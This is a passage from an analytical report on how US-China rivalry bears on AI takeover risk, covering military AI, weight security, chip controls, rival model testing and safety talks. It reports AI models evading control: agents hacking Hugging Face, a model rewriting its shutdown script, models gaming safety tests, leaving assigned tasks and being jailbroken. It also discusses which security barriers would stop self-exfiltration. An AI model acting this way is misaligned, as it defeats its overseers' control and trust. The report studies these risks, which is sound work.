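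The government has a reasonable case. Elected leaders have a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights, and Kane and Chaudhry also see a problem with leaving such policy to private firms. Having eight suppliers may also be safer than having one, since a fault in one model need not affect the others. But that benefit depends on testing, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

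The dispute shows that the government was willing to remove an outside restraint it had previously accepted, but it shows less about why. Hegseth issued his order before the war with Iran began, so that war can't explain the demand, though he might have been thinking of China. Any government might resent a supplier's veto, even in a peaceful world.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Most of the evidence on delegation in combat comes from the war in Ukraine. CSIS estimates that both sides use drones for about 80 per cent of their strike missions. Most of these drones are remotely controlled, so counting them would greatly overstate how many decisions the armies have handed to AI. A strike with a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by video, typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

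Military drones have become more autonomous mainly because of jamming. When electronic warfare, distance or terrain breaks the radio link, a drone that can't act alone falls or drifts off course. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are therefore already routine. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal, but people still chose the groups of targets.

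Russia appears to have gone furthest in handing decisions to AI. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. It is unclear how independent the drone is in practice. CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later in the same paper it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A Ukrainian swarm also reportedly attacked without human input near Chasiv Yar in 2024, but according to Wondrasek the report is unconfirmed, and Kyiv denies fielding such systems.

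Jamming is a consequence of war, so in that sense the conflict did cause this delegation. But a broken radio link is no reason to let an AI agent plan a campaign at headquarters, where communications are much better. Both armies also use drones guided through fibre-optic cables, which jamming doesn't affect. If their crews adopted automatic target selection as quickly as the crews of radio-controlled drones did, a shortage of pilots or time would be a more likely cause than jamming.

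Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, deserves more attention than the V2U. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. It now gathers reports from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, analyses live video with AI and keeps drones out of each other's way. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so it could hardly coordinate them without such software. Russia is building its own version, called Svod. CSIS expects software like this to "eventually" make the decisions at every step from detecting a target to attacking it. For now, Delta mostly coordinates people. Assigning targets without a commander's approval would be the change to watch for.

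### China and the nuclear pledges

There is much less public evidence on China. In NSPM-11, Trump accused America's competitors of employing military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he gave no figures, and a rival would probably make this accusation whether or not it was true. China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09 in which outsiders could see a rule change.

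In United Nations talks in 2022, China proposed to treat autonomous weapons as unacceptable if they had a set of features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. On a strict reading, a weapon with an off switch would be acceptable. The proposal is some evidence of the rules China might accept, but not of how its officers use targeting software.

In the clearest joint statement so far, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rivals can evidently agree on a limit to delegation, but they gave up little here, because neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision. Nobody can verify the pledge. It also leaves room for using AI to assess whether missiles are on their way, and that assessment could influence a president's decision almost as much as letting the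 AI make it.

An American rule from the same period went further, banning the use of AI to remove a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions (DiNapoli 2026, *The End of the Loop*). The rule was part of the guidance that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its "associated guidance", and the new public text does not mention nuclear weapons. The rule may survive in a classified annex or in separate nuclear procedures. Even if it has lapsed, that would be weak evidence that anyone wanted AI in nuclear command, because Trump cancelled a whole package of Biden's policies at once.

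The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a narrower ban. Its draft defence bill, approved on 10 June 2026, would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Liang, the bill would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

### Why commanders may hold back

Kempkey and colleagues point out that commanders may value reliability more than speed. Michael Horowitz, whose job at the Pentagon in 2022 was to update Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new revision because he trusted the military to put reliability first. Kane and Chaudhry likewise argue that operators refuse or work around systems they don't trust, so good tests would speed up adoption.

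Some weapons do less on their own than they could. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has not ruled it out directly. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars without an operator in the early 1990s. If military competition quickly removed people from every decision a machine could make, fully autonomous weapons should be far more common by now.

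In the war with Iran, too, human judgment was still central to choosing targets, according to Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). In peacetime offices, adoption is often slower than official speeches suggest. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Security approval for a single system can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting it in under six months.

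Rules can also tighten as use grows. The Senate committee's draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a register of failures and near misses. Much of this text came from a Democratic bill, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. However, the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and Liang considered the draft's prospects in the full Congress uncertain.

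Horowitz's argument is convincing for faults that soldiers notice, but weaker for rare failures in a system they have come to trust. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which ran largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. An official inquiry found that when the system's assumptions broke down, its operators had no way to question the sensor data. The Patriot had been tested for decades and did only one job, whereas commercial language models do many jobs and change every few months.

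Commanders also need someone to measure how reliable AI systems are. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office then dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In the latest public test of Maven, from 2024, the system identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has no independent way to check whether that gap has closed. Maven has still spread to every command, which suggests that commanders don't always insist on reliability first. They may be accepting lower accuracy in return for speed.

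### What to count

The $54 billion request has the weaknesses of military AI budgets described earlier, and even if Congress approves it, much of the money would buy aircraft that people still steer. Letting an AI agent issue orders over a military network could cost almost nothing and give AI far more power. Speeches are no better as an indicator, because ministers also give them to impress Congress, contractors and the enemy.

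Counting the steps before a strike that people no longer carry out would be more useful than asking whether a human is in the loop. American doctrine calls for four steps: identifying the target, estimating harm to civilians, reviewing the strike's legality and getting a commander's approval. An observer could record which of these a person carries out for each type of strike. If software took over the first two, people would have handed over much of the decision, yet officials could still truthfully say that a human was in the loop.

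Time per decision is harder to interpret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that short decision times and automation bias turn supervision into rubber-stamping, and the experiments with cadets and civilians described earlier give some reason for concern. But a headquarters can maintain a high overall pace without rushing each check, as a calculation from Kane and Chaudhry's figures for Maven shows.

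| Pace | Average interval | People needed if each check takes five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | 86 seconds | 4 at any time |
| 5,000 targets in a day, reported by Project Maven | 17 seconds | 18 at any time |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, a stated goal | 3.6 seconds | 84 at any time |

Even the opening day in Iran would have required only four reviewers on duty at a time, so the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone skipped the checks. Investigators need to know how long each reviewer actually spent on them. The best-known figure comes from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom Israel's Lavender system flagged as a suspected militant in Gaza. The officers put the system's error rate at about 10 per cent, which would mean some 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 flagged people.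 The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

The time officers spend reviewing each target an AI recommends is an imperfect measure of human control, because some targets take longer to verify than others. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a warship but far too little to establish that a man in a city is a fighter. A better test would hide known errors among the AI's recommendations in an exercise and count how many of them the officers catch at wartime speed. If they missed 40 out of 50, their approval would offer little protection, however long they took.

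Test waivers would be the easiest of these to publish. The Barrier Removal Board could release a monthly total, broken down by kind of system, without naming any weapon. The breakdown matters because a waiver for an office chatbot is trivial compared with one for an agent that can act on a weapons network. A falling total could mean either that the department had become more cautious or that it had abolished the rules and had nothing left to waive.

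Little information about how fast armed forces hand decisions to AI is public now. The Pentagon declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had gone through review under Directive 3000.09 (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023), and it was hardly more open three years later (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The Senate's proposed register of failures would help if Congress passed it and let researchers see the data.

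Because every US combatant command has Maven, comparing them could show unusually well whether rivalry leads armed forces to remove human approvals. Suppose China revealed a much faster targeting system, and the US Pacific command then removed more approvals than the Latin America command, although both ran the same version of Maven. Better software or a new government in Washington could not easily explain the difference, because either would affect both commands alike. The Pacific command might still have had other reasons, such as a shortage of analysts, so an investigator would also need to know how fast each command was removing approvals before China revealed its system.

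## Security, export controls and scrutiny of a rival's AI

The record of rivalry includes more than hurried tests and looser military rules. Hostile states also guard their models, withhold chips from each other, look for faults in each other's AI and may threaten to sabotage each other's projects. These measures could make AI takeover less likely, but only if they hinder misaligned AI systems as well as foreign governments.

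### Guarding the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights. They advised developers to keep fewer copies, give fewer people access and monitor every system that holds a copy.

Fear of Chinese copying has led at least one AI company to tighten its security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models, had limited sensitive projects to cleared staff, moved some technology to offline computers, and blocked unapproved internet connections.

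Companies also tighten security for reasons other than rivalry. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls because it could not rule out that its newest model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The controls included a cap on how fast data can leave the company's servers and a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights. They mainly targeted criminals and other non-state attackers, so they are weak evidence about rivalry between states.

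Some of these barriers only stop people, but others would also hinder a misaligned model. For example, a one-terabyte file would take about 12 days to send through a connection capped at one megabyte a second, whether a spy or the model was sending it.

| Measure | Hinders an outside thief | Hinders a model copying itself out | Hinders a model misusing its access inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
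| Cap on outgoing data | Yes | Yes | No |
| No internet connection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two people approve access to the weights | Yes | Yes, if software can't bypass them | No |
| Fingerprint scanners and staff vetting | Yes | No | No |
| Projects closed to most staff | Yes | No | No, and fewer people might notice |

The last column shows the main weakness. A misaligned model already runs on the company's computers, so it could sabotage safety research or start unauthorised copies of itself there without crossing any outer barrier.

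A year after OpenAI's reported security clampdown, a swarm of 700 of its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The new measures may have hindered spies, but they did not contain these agents. The barriers around a test may, however, be weaker than those around the weights.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this, and China called the accusation groundless. Developers can respond by banning suspicious accounts or hiding their models' reasoning. Neither measure restrains a misaligned model, and hiding the reasoning leaves outside testers with less evidence.

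Engineers could test whether security lowers takeover risk by having a model try to steal its own weights and measuring how often it succeeds. If it succeeded as often after a security drive as before, the drive would have done nothing to reduce takeover risk. If outside evaluators lost access, that would also be evidence against a reduction in risk, though Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that a company can protect its weights and still give evaluators access.

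### Chip controls and the gap with China

The United States requires a licence to export powerful AI chips to China. Its October 2023 rules set the main threshold at a score of 4,800. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400. Other rules cover chipmaking machines.

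Chinese developers have found ways around the controls. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists smuggled chips, data centres in other countries and distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot obtained advanced chips directly and through clusters in Thailand, and distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model.

If the controls work, Chinese models should lag behind American ones. Most published estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts back from the day a model's weights came out to the day a public closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's collection of findings,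 includes a separate estimate for hacking. So does the UK government's AI Security Institute, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests. Its estimates appear in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and, for an earlier model, in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

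| Source | Chinese model | Ability | Lag behind leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

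The lag grows every day until the next Chinese release, which is why Raschka's figure for the same model rose by 29 days in 29 days. The lag at release is so the better number to follow. It was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. UK AISI also found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from its range of 6–10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI put the overall lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four in May 2026, so the trend isn't clear. These figures all exclude the stronger models that companies haven't released.

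Export controls do not directly slow frontier AI development, because they don't limit the chips that American developers can buy. They may even speed it up slightly by leaving more chips for those developers. Their effect on Chinese developers is harder to judge, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. That is consistent with a shortage caused by export controls, but OpenAI, which was not subject to them, closed a subscription plan for a similar reason two months later.

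Distillation may matter more than chips to China's AI progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committee wants tougher measures against China, which is a reason to treat the finding with some care. If the finding is right, though, a pause by the leading American companies would also slow their Chinese followers, who would have less to copy. American companies would then have more room for caution than they usually admit.

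Slowing the follower lowers takeover risk only if the leader uses the time for safety. In one recent example, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 for safety reasons, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The two-month delay is about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so it is doubtful that chip controls made the delay possible.

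The controls could also make the follower less careful, as the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and because the figures are a single total for 2021 to 2026, they can't show whether the controls made any difference. A yearly breakdown would be more useful.

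The case that export controls lower takeover risk would be weaker if Chinese developers' lag at release did not grow after Washington tightened the controls, or if it grew but American companies released models just as fast as before. The sale of H200s offers a test of whether access to chips affects the lag. If Chinese companies that received the chips gained no more ground than those that didn't, a lack of chips was probably not what held them back.

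### Testing a rival's models

Rival governments have a motive to publish each other's faults. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. In July 2026 it reported that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw.

Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, five weeks later. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, Baptista and Chen reported. It also planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks for more security checks, according to the business news site KrASIA, and to limit the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. These measures may have been a response to CAISI, but GLM-5.3 was also better at hacking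 than its predecessor, which alone would have been a reason for more protection.

The new protection was weak in any case. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in this result, but anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and check it.

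Chinese models may be improving on another fault. Just Security describes them as especially vulnerable to instructions hidden in the material they read, but in CAISI's tests, none of the publicly known attacks of this kind hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer against new attacks than other open-weight models did. Z.ai may have learned from CAISI's earlier criticism of DeepSeek, or it may have wanted a product that customers could trust.

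Most of these faults concern misuse, in which a model complies too readily, rather than misalignment. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of CAISI's work under the centre's new name, covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. It does not mention loss of control.

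Tests of hacking skill at least indicate how much damage a misaligned model could do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

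Private testers have examined behaviour more closely related to takeover. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In late November, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The 40 per cent figure matters more for an open-weight model, because people who download the weights do not get the filters.

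About a week later, DeepSeek published a risk policy that names loss of control as one of four main dangers. Liu reports that the company will run tests without those filters on every model it plans to open, and that an internal committee must approve the release of any model that matches or beats the best open-weight one. Scrutiny would be protective if it led to policies like this, but this case is poor evidence that rivalry produces them. A company could hardly have written such a policy in a week, and Concordia AI is itself based in Beijing. The committee rule also depends on competitors, since a DeepSeek model could stop needing approval if another company released a stronger open-weight model.

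Scrutiny by rivals is also weakest for the models that matter most. American officials can download and test Chinese weights, but Chinese officials can't do this with the leading American models, which are closed. If the first dangerously misaligned system is a frontier model, it will probably be one that rivals have been least able to examine.

Politics can also hinder scrutiny of a rival's AI. The former State Department official who wrote the Just Security article saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, after which the Commerce Department left the results unpublished for months. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates". A Chinese engineer could easily dismiss a real fault reported alongside that slogan. Testers may also miss some faults because Chinese models increasingly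 recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro described one scenario in its reasoning as probably fictional.

Scrutiny would have failed as a protection if developers left publicly reported faults unfixed in their next models, or if they stopped releasing weights to avoid embarrassment. The second response is ambiguous, because keeping the weights closed would also let developers withdraw a dangerous model.

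### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other from trying to build superintelligence alone, an arrangement Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it can control the result, because success would let it dominate them and failure could destroy everyone. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying. Rivals might start by secretly tampering with training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them.

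The three believe this already describes the great powers' position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and be more open about their projects.

Deterrence, if it worked, would lower takeover risk more directly than anything else in this section, because it would stop the most dangerous projects. The main objection is that states can't see what they are supposed to deter. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, so a government might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Rendall and colleagues' warning that fast shifts in power tempt states to strike first also applies here.

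Sabotage could also cause the failure it is meant to prevent. An attacker who corrupts training data to slow a project might leave behind a model that works well but has goals nobody intended. A developer that expects attacks may hide its work and spread it over many sites, which would make inspection harder. Sabotage also conflicts with the first protective effect, because barriers that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs, so rivalry can't deliver the full benefit of both.

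Successful deterrence would leave few traces, and covert sabotage would look like an engineering failure. The clearest sign of deterrence would be a government slowing a project after a specific foreign threat. Air defences around data centres, or official statements of what would trigger an attack, would be weaker signs, because a state might have other reasons for either.

None of this appears in the public record so far. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their delays in 2026 to their own safety concerns. The US government has put "Super Intelligence" in the name of its testing centre, and the Chinese objections that Lim and Kok describe are to measures that would stop China from catching up. Such objections fit a state that is competing better than one preparing to stop the race. Still, the theory predicts threats only when someone gets close to superintelligence, so their absence now is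 weak evidence against it. If a rival learned that a project was close and responded only by speeding up its own, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

### Whether near-parity helps

A related argument is that rivalry is safer when neither side is far ahead. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* puts the gap between the US and China at seven months, calls this essentially parity, and welcomes it because any system of governance needs both powers to accept it. The article points out that the US used nuclear weapons only while no other country had them. Once the Soviet Union had caught up, fear of mutual destruction prevented their use, and the two countries later negotiated limits.

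The nuclear history fits only loosely. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests from 1963, and in both years the American arsenal was still several times larger than the Soviet one. Evidently, the weaker power only had to be able to do unacceptable damage for agreement to be possible. The equivalent in AI is unclear, since being seven months behind might mean very little or might decide the outcome.

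Near-parity also increases the pressure to hurry. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead leaves the leader less room for safety. In an example from the ISS article itself, the US government lifted its export block on Anthropic's Mythos because it feared losing its narrow lead over China. The claim that chip controls lower takeover risk by widening the gap contradicts the claim that rivalry lowers it by closing the gap.

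The two governments agreed to more talks on AI safety in September 2026, while the gap was small. But the talks followed the Hugging Face attack, which would have worried both governments however large the gap was. If Chinese models keep catching up and each government treats the other's progress as a reason to drop its own limits, as Washington reportedly did with Mythos, the case for parity will look much weaker.

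## Whether rival blocs share safety information

If rivalry leads governments to withhold methods for catching deceptive AI systems from each other, the side without them is more likely to deploy a misaligned system, and a takeover that began in one country would spread to others. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for incidents. So far neither government is publicly known to have given the other a test result.

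### Where safety and capability overlap

Safety information should be easier for a state to share with a rival than capability information, because sharing capability information gives away part of the state's lead. If American researchers warn Chinese engineers that a common test fails to detect deception, the warning doesn't make Chinese models more powerful, and it makes Americans slightly safer because a misaligned Chinese system could harm them too.

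Safety information often overlaps with information that could help a rival. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make AI systems do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. An army would also value a model that reliably follows orders. A test of hacking skill may contain working attacks, and a rival can learn from the results how strong the model is. A saboteur can use details of a monitoring system to avoid it, and if developers publish those details, they may end up in the training data of later models.

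In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggests that the US and Chinese governments could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the fault. Singer says they should not reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. Singer also wants AI companies to advise the negotiators, who might otherwise give away trade secrets without noticing.

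Sharing safety information works better for methods than for results. General advice on red teams is fairly harmless to share, but much of it is already published. A rival would learn more from a specific failure, such as a model that copied itself to another server in three attempts out of ten, but a government would least like to disclose that kind of result.

### What Washington revealed about its nuclear locks

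The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would take similar precautions.

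The Americans disclosed that the locks existed, what they were for and roughly how they worked. They withheld the codes, the detailed designs and how each lock connected to the rest of the weapon. An engineer who knows exactly how a lock interrupts the firing circuit also knows something about the circuit, and perhaps how to bypass the lock.

The same difficulty came up with Pakistan. Sanger and Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but had decided not to share the locks themselves. Pakistani officials suspected that American technology might contain a hidden off switch. A Chinese developer would probably suspect the same of American monitoring software, however well it worked.

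The precedent shows that a state can tell a bitter rival about a safety measure without trust or a treaty. It is weaker evidence that doing so helps, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of their warheads. McNaughton's speech may have had little to do with the locks they later adopted.

### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from technical ministries. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about chip controls. They issued no joint statement and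 agreed on no project.

Singer blames a mismatch between the American technical experts, who came to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese diplomats, who wanted the export controls lifted. He advises Washington to keep refusing to trade chips for safety promises. That would protect the controls, but it would also deny China what it most wanted from the talks, so the talks' success would depend on Chinese officials wanting safety information for its own sake.

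Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing. On 19 May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to start a government dialogue on it. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers soybeans, beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Keeping models from these actors is meant to prevent misuse by people, and it would do little against a misaligned model.

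Bessent proposed the alert system to Vice-Premier He Lifeng during talks in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of these trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), although the Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier. The choice of setting is notable because trade negotiators are not the people who test models.

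### Two texts of one agreement

The leaders approved the dialogue and the channel at their Washington summit a few days later, and this time both governments mentioned AI in their summaries. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
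| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The passages are otherwise so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters little as long as Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. But if a later official took it to mean only systems far beyond human ability, the American side could argue that the channel did not cover an accident with ordinary agents.

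More importantly, the texts commit the two governments to exchange views but not data, and they don't mention tests or companies or define an incident. The full Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. According to the list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

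Even so, there was some progress between May and September. Both governments have now published the promise with a date. This helps because a government can easily forget a promise that only the other has announced.

### What the incident channel is supposed to carry

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let each country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)).

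The limit to a country's own models leaves gaps. Anyone can download many Chinese models, so if one went wrong on a server in Brazil, nobody might be responsible for it. American officials have a testing centre that looks for dangerous faults and might find one in a Chinese model, a case Bessent's description doesn't clearly cover.

"Serious" is just as open to interpretation. Lim and Kok reported that in September Bessent had spoken of incidents that could threaten national security. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July would probably count, but a less dramatic incident might not. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached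 patient records. No Chinese computer was involved, so an official might reasonably decide not to call Beijing. But a model leaving its assigned task during training is closer to the start of a takeover than many incidents that harm more people.

A low threshold would catch more of these cases but would also produce many alerts, each of which might embarrass the sender or reveal a weakness. With a high threshold, the governments might not use the channel until the damage was obvious to everyone. They could reduce the problem by using two levels, with urgent calls for anything that looks like an attack and a monthly written list for the rest.

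Public statements also leave open who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism doesn't require strategic trust, only recognition that both countries are vulnerable. He thinks it needs designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought such a mechanism was easily achievable but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively. Lim and Kok add that earlier direct lines have a mixed record and that the plan leaves out the companies. That omission is serious because OpenAI's engineers would know about a rogue OpenAI model long before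 the Treasury did.

Even a perfect channel would carry only a little safety information. A message such as "One of our models is loose and we did not order this" may prevent a war, but it doesn't help the other side prevent the same fault in its own models. To do that, the other side would need the first side's engineers to explain afterwards how the model got out.

### What happened in November

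Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and discussed AI. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange that both texts had promised. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for it, and neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor Bessent's remarks the next day mention such an exchange. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

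The participants described the results differently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. But in the same interview he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A rule covering only major actions would allow software to choose thousands of individual targets once a general had approved the campaign.

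Trump told NBC that the US and China both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation of AI.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not report that the leaders agreed to either, and it mentions no military pledge, so the evidence for that pledge is Bessent's statement. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but the White House announced it in formal language at the time.

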